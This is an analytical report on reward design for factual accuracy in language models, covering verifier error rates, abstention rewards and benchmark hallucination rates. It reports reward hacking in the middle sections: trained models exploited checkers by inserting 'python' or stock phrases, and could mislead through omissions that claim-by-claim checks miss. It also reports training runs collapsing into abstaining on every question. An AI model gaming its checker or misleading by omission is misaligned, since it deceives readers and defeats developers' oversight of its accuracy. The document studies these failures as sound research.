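ChatGPT 3.5 was unsure about far more true headlines than false ones in the earlier experiment, so the choice of v would have mattered a great deal if its verdicts had served as rewards. Penalising "unsure" (v = 0) would give a J of 3/20 − 0/20, or 0.15, while penalising only refuted headlines (v = 1) would give 16/20 − 2/20, or 0.70. A higher v would weaken the signal for a verifier that leaves more false claims than true ones unresolved. Before choosing v, a developer can use claims whose truth is known to measure the shares of true and false claims that the verifier leaves unresolved.

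### Forcing a ruling or withholding it

Whether withholding a verdict improves the signal depends on how good the verifier's guesses are. In an invented example, two verifiers check 100 true and 100 false claims. In each group, 60 claims are easy and 40 are hard. Both verifiers are wrong on 5% of the easy claims. The first must rule on every claim and is wrong on 40% of the hard ones. The second leaves all the hard claims unresolved.

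| | Rules on everything | Withholds on hard claims |
|---|---|---|
| True claims supported | 81 | 57 |
| True claims refuted | 19 | 3 |
| False claims supported | 19 | 3 |
| False claims refuted | 81 | 57 |
| Unresolved claims | 0 | 80 |
| J on the claims it rules on | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| J over all claims | 0.62 | 0.54 |

The second verifier's rulings are far more reliable, but it gives a slightly weaker signal because the first verifier's guesses, which are right 60% of the time, still carry some information. (The choice of v doesn't affect J here, since the second verifier leaves equal numbers of true and false claims unresolved.) If errors were random, a developer who cared only about learning speed might prefer the verifier that rules on every claim.

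The result changes when the verifier is wrong on most hard claims, perhaps because many websites repeat the same false anecdotes. If it is wrong on 60% of them, its J over all claims drops to 0.46, below the other verifier's 0.54. On the hard claims alone, J is −0.2, so training on them favours the false versions even though the overall J is positive. Withholding verdicts on hard claims avoids this problem. Developers should therefore measure J separately for different kinds of claim.

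Binary RAR is especially sensitive to false alarms, because a single wrongly found contradiction gives an entirely true answer a reward of 0.

J is also a poor guide to errors that a model can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model's solve rate fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. In another study, the judge tended to accept stock openings, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". Such an error may be rare before training and common afterwards, so a J measured on the original model's answers can be badly out of date.

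This strengthens the case for withholding a verdict on hard claims. A verifier that guesses on them will accept some false ones, and a model may learn which kinds it accepts. Leaving hard claims unresolved prevents this, but only if v is low enough that the model can't easily earn reward from unresolved claims.

### Training for the checker's approval

A broader objection to all these rewards is that the developer wants true answers, but training can raise only what the checker credits. As a model gets better at earning credit, it may exploit this difference more. It might then make fewer false statements but mislead more through omissions, implications and stories that no claim-by-claim check would catch. Readers could be worse off if a good factuality score also made them trust the model more.

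The Ellenby answer could be misleading in this way without making any false claims. "The builder's records list four deaths" is true, but it leaves out the newspaper's count of eleven. A verifier would mark it supported, and a reader would probably conclude that four people died. A model could also suggest something false through several true statements, or omit a warning that readers would expect.

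One reply is that explicit falsehoods are a sensible place to start. Evans and colleagues propose extending a narrow standard with follow-up questions. If a system answers truthfully, a user can ask whether its last answer was misleading. Someone who asked this about the four deaths should learn about the newspaper. But the user has to think of the question, and the developer has to train the system to answer it honestly, which again requires a way to judge whether an answer is misleading.

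A second reply is that an imperfect checker can still improve a model if its errors are random and J is positive. This is true, but the objection is about errors that a model can exploit, and the examples of off-topic facts, one-word answers and stock phrases show that models do find them. The models in those examples didn't need a plan to deceive, because the reward favored the wrong behavior.

Others suggest that such standards may still help with systems too weak to manipulate people skilfully. That could justify using the standards for some products now, but the argument weakens as models become more capable, and it requires a way to tell when a system has become too capable for the standards to help.

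A developer can reduce the risk by judging success with a different measure from the one that supplies the reward. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* used a fast version of VeriScore in training and the original in its final tests, which guards against quirks of the fast version but not against flaws both versions share. Gupta and Joshi recommend tracking a more trustworthy measure alongside the reward, and measuring the verifier's errors on the model's own answers at the start and end of training. For long answers, the more trustworthy measure could be ratings from people who read a sample of answers in full and are told to look for omissions and vague wording as well as false claims. If the reward keeps rising while their ratings don't, the model is probably learning to score well with the verifier without giving better answers.

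## Rewarding a model for saying it does not know

A verifier can return a third verdict, "unresolved", and a model answering a question can similarly abstain by saying that it doesn't know. Researchers have mostly studied abstention with short questions that have a known answer, which lets a grader mark each response as correct, incorrect or an abstention without searching for evidence.

Suppose someone asks when Ellenby Bridge opened, and the model's best guess, 1894, has a 60% chance of being right. Whether training teaches the model to give that date or to abstain depends on how the developer scores correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

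### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores 0.01 points on average, more than a blank. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth grades answers on a scale from 1 to 10 and may still rate an abstention below an answer with invented details.

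The errors start earlier, in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the error rate on such facts after this stage is at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain on these questions, but scoring answers only as right or wrong discourages that.

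The paper doesn't train a model to test this argument, but later experiments support it. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) each trained small open models with a reward that treats an abstention like a wrong answer, and the models almost stopped abstaining.

### A stated confidence target

Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to put a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question and ask the model to answer only if its confidence is higher. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns this on average:

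p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The result is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering beats abstaining only when the model's confidence exceeds the target. For the opening date, where p is 0.6, the scores are:

| Target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
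| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | Abstain |

(The paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which doesn't match its own formula.)

Some exams, including India's JEE and NEET, already deduct marks for wrong answers and tell candidates so. Telling the model about the penalty matters too, because a hidden penalty favors bold models at some settings and cautious ones at others. A model that knows the confidence target can adjust when it answers, so one model can be the best at every target. Evaluators can also ask the same questions at several targets and check that errors fall as the target rises. Kalai and colleagues want to add targets to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a few separate honesty tests would have little influence by comparison.

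Like the verifier's penalty rule, the method works only if the model's confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues note that models are often well calibrated after the first stage of training but may become less so during reinforcement learning.

### The threshold implied by a reward

A reward can imply a confidence threshold without stating one. Let c be the reward for a correct answer, s for an abstention and w for a wrong answer. Answering pays when p × c + (1 − p) × w is greater than s, which rearranges to:

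p > (s − w)/(c − w)

(The earlier rule for when a verifier should withhold a ruling compares expected costs in the same way.)

| Reward | Correct | Abstention | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong grading | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/2 |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2/3 |

If the model has a 60% chance of being right about the 1894 date, it should give the date under TruthRL's reward and abstain under that of KnowRL, one of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce. This calculation leaves out the terms in KnowRL's full reward for the format of the answer and the facts in the model's reasoning. Binary RAR rewards an abstention as much as a right answer, so without its drift penalty the threshold for answering would be a 100% chance of being right.

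These thresholds describe the best policy under each reward. Training doesn't always find it.

### Results with TruthRL

Wei and colleagues trained two models with GRPO on one set of factual questions and tested them on four sets. The table gives the average percentages of right and wrong answers. Nearly all the remaining responses were abstentions.

| Model and evidence | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | TruthRL |
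|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, own knowledge | 32.1 right, 53.1 wrong | 36.7 right, 63.3 wrong | 31.0 right, 20.5 wrong |
| Llama 3.1 8B, retrieved documents | 37.7 right, 54.1 wrong | 52.2 right, 47.7 wrong | 44.4 right, 18.8 wrong |
| Qwen2.5 7B, own knowledge | 22.7 right, 61.4 wrong | 28.6 right, 70.6 wrong | 18.6 right, 12.9 wrong |
| Qwen2.5 7B, retrieved documents | 38.6 right, 46.5 wrong | 47.9 right, 50.1 wrong | 37.6 right, 14.6 wrong |

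TruthRL produced 6 to 10 percentage points fewer right answers than the right-or-wrong reward, and 29 to 58 points fewer wrong ones. If the only change was that the models abstained more, they would have correctly answered only 12% to 22% of the extra questions they abstained on. That is well below the 50% threshold, so the extra abstentions seem justified on average.

Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5, which imply thresholds of 25% and 75%. They conclude that a reward of 0 is best because it gave the largest gap between right and wrong answers (37.2 points, compared with 30.8 and 34.7). But this measure, like that reward, gives an abstention no value. If an abstention is worth half a right answer, the model trained with 0.5 scores higher, about 52 to 49.

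### How training can collapse into constant abstention

Gao and colleagues found that the same fixed reward soon taught their model to abstain on every question when the batch size was 64. Larger batches prevented this, but accuracy still dropped early in training.

Early in training, many of the groups of responses that GRPO compares contain only wrong answers and abstentions. If a group has six wrong answers scored −1 and two abstentions scored 0, its average is −0.75, so the abstentions are above average and become more likely. Lowering the abstention reward to −0.9 wouldn't weaken this effect, because the standard version of GRPO divides by the spread of the scores. Groups that contain a right answer can make abstentions less likely, but they are less common at this stage. Once the model always abstains, every response gets the same score and learning stops.

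KARL sets the reward for abstaining according to the group of responses to each question. If at least one response is right, the method treats the question as one the model can answer, and an abstention scores −1, like a wrong answer. If none is right, an abstention scores 1. In the first stage of training, KARL uses a right-or-wrong reward for half the questions, so that the model learns to answer more questions before it learns when to abstain. Using that reward for all the questions in the first stage failed, because the model stopped abstaining and the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce.

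On NaturalQuestions, a set of short factual questions, Llama answered 34.9% right and 11.5% wrong after training with the fixed reward, and 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong after training with KARL. KARL therefore produced 7.8 points more right answers and 5.2 points more wrong ones. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring, KARL does better than the fixed reward at confidence targets below 0.6 and worse at higher ones.

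KARL counts a question as answerable if the model gets it right just once in eight responses, which probably explains the extra errors. A model that gets a question right one time in five has an 83% chance of passing this test. If it passes, KARL penalises it for abstaining, although any single answer is usually wrong.

### Varying the abstention reward

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the reward for abstaining for two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Right answers earned 1 and wrong answers −1.

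| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Granite (2 billion parameters) abstained | Qwen (4 billion) abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

The implied thresholds explain much of this. Each question had four options, so a random guess is right 25% of the time, and a threshold of 25% gives no reason to abstain. Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right and Qwen 67.5%. Granite's accuracy is below the 50% threshold, where it began to abstain on most questions, while Qwen's is above even the 65% threshold.

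The models weren't abstaining at random, though. With a reward of 0, Granite was right on about 71% of the questions it still answered. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

### A higher score with fewer right answers

Amatya and colleagues tested the released KnowRL model on 500 questions from SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions. These are the counts that their percentages imply:

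| | Starting model | KnowRL |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions | 51 | 465 |
| Right answers | 9 | 2 |
| Wrong answers | 440 | 33 |
| Score (right answers as a share of questions answered) | 2.00% | 5.71% |

The score nearly triples, although the model gets seven fewer questions right, because the denominator excludes abstentions. KnowRL gives far fewer wrong answers, and a model that is right 2% of the time should abstain on almost everything if the threshold for answering is two-thirds. But the higher score isn't evidence that the model has more knowledge, and publishing the counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions would make that clear.

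The same abstention reward also led to opposite results when Amatya and colleagues retrained KnowRL. A run that used the paper's learning rate and started with supervised training ended with an abstention rate of 0.2%. Four other runs, which skipped the supervised training or used the higher learning rate in the released code, ended with rates of about 97% or more. The threshold implied by the reward is therefore a poor predictor of how often a particular run will abstain.

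### What current models do when they don't know

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with a test of factual recall. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The October 2026 version has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that aren't correct, including partial answers and abstentions. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort in September, on the previous version of the test.

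The rate doesn't measure how much a model knows. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on the other 20. Its rate is 50%. If it learns the answers to the 20 questions it abstained on, its rate rises to 100%, although it makes no more errors. If it instead abstains on 20 questions it had answered correctly, its rate falls to 33%. In September 2026 the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B, which presumably knows little and abstains on most questions. The rate also can't distinguish a guess from a sincere mistake, because it counts wrong answers regardless of the model's confidence in them.

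The firm's net score does take knowledge into account. It appears to be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which implies the same 50% threshold as TruthRL's reward. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, which together with its hallucination rate implies about 59% right and 5% wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46 at maximum effort and got 68% right, which implies about 22% wrong and a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. Fable would therefore be the better choice for someone who accepts answers at 30% confidence, and Carbon for someone who requires at least 50%.

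Guessing also lowers a model's score in the firm's overall ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate, reversed so that a lower rate scores higher, a weight of 5%. This partly does what Kalai and colleagues asked for.

### Whether abstention makes models less useful

One objection to training a model to abstain is that it will withhold answers people could have used, and some of the experiments support this. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the fixed reward cut Qwen's right answers on NaturalQuestions from 23.0% to 11.9%. Llama's accuracy also fell on tasks outside the training data, from 64.3% to 53.4% on a varied set of reasoning problems.

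Jha and colleagues' results on open-ended mathematics are less favourable to abstention. The Granite model hardly ever abstained on these problems, so reinforcement learning alone had almost no abstentions to reward, and the model ended with 66% right and 34% wrong. When Jha and colleagues first taught it to abstain, using randomly relabelled examples, it ended with 35% right and 26% wrong. This reduced errors but also cut the margin of right answers over wrong ones from 32 points to 9. Random relabelling probably caused some of this drop, since it teaches a model to abstain on problems it can solve.

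This loss isn't inevitable. With retrieved documents, TruthRL raised Llama's share of right answers from 37.7% to 44.4%, and the model's score on school mathematics rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%. KARL kept Llama within two points of its original accuracy on the reasoning problems. Among commercial models, GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis reported no loss of accuracy. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison shows that a model can guess less and stay accurate, but it doesn't establish that an abstention reward has no downside.

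How bad it is to abstain also depends on the user. A wrong guess does little harm in a pub quiz but could do a lot when the question is about a dose of medicine. TruthRL, KARL and KnowRL each train with one reward scheme for all users. A stated target would let the same model guess in the quiz and abstain on the dose. That seems feasible, since the larger Binary RAR model could still give the answers it had learned to withhold.

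Long answers need a finer approach, because abstaining on a whole answer also discards the parts that are probably right. In their simplest treatment, Kalai and colleagues count a long answer as wrong if it contains any falsehood, though they suggest that degrees of error would be more natural. The earlier answer with ten claims, each 95% likely to be true, had a 60% chance of being free of errors, so the model would abstain at a target of 0.75. Applying the target to each claim would keep all ten, and Liu and Wang's fixed penalty per claim already works this way. The model could then give Ellenby Bridge's opening date and say that it doesn't know how many workers died.
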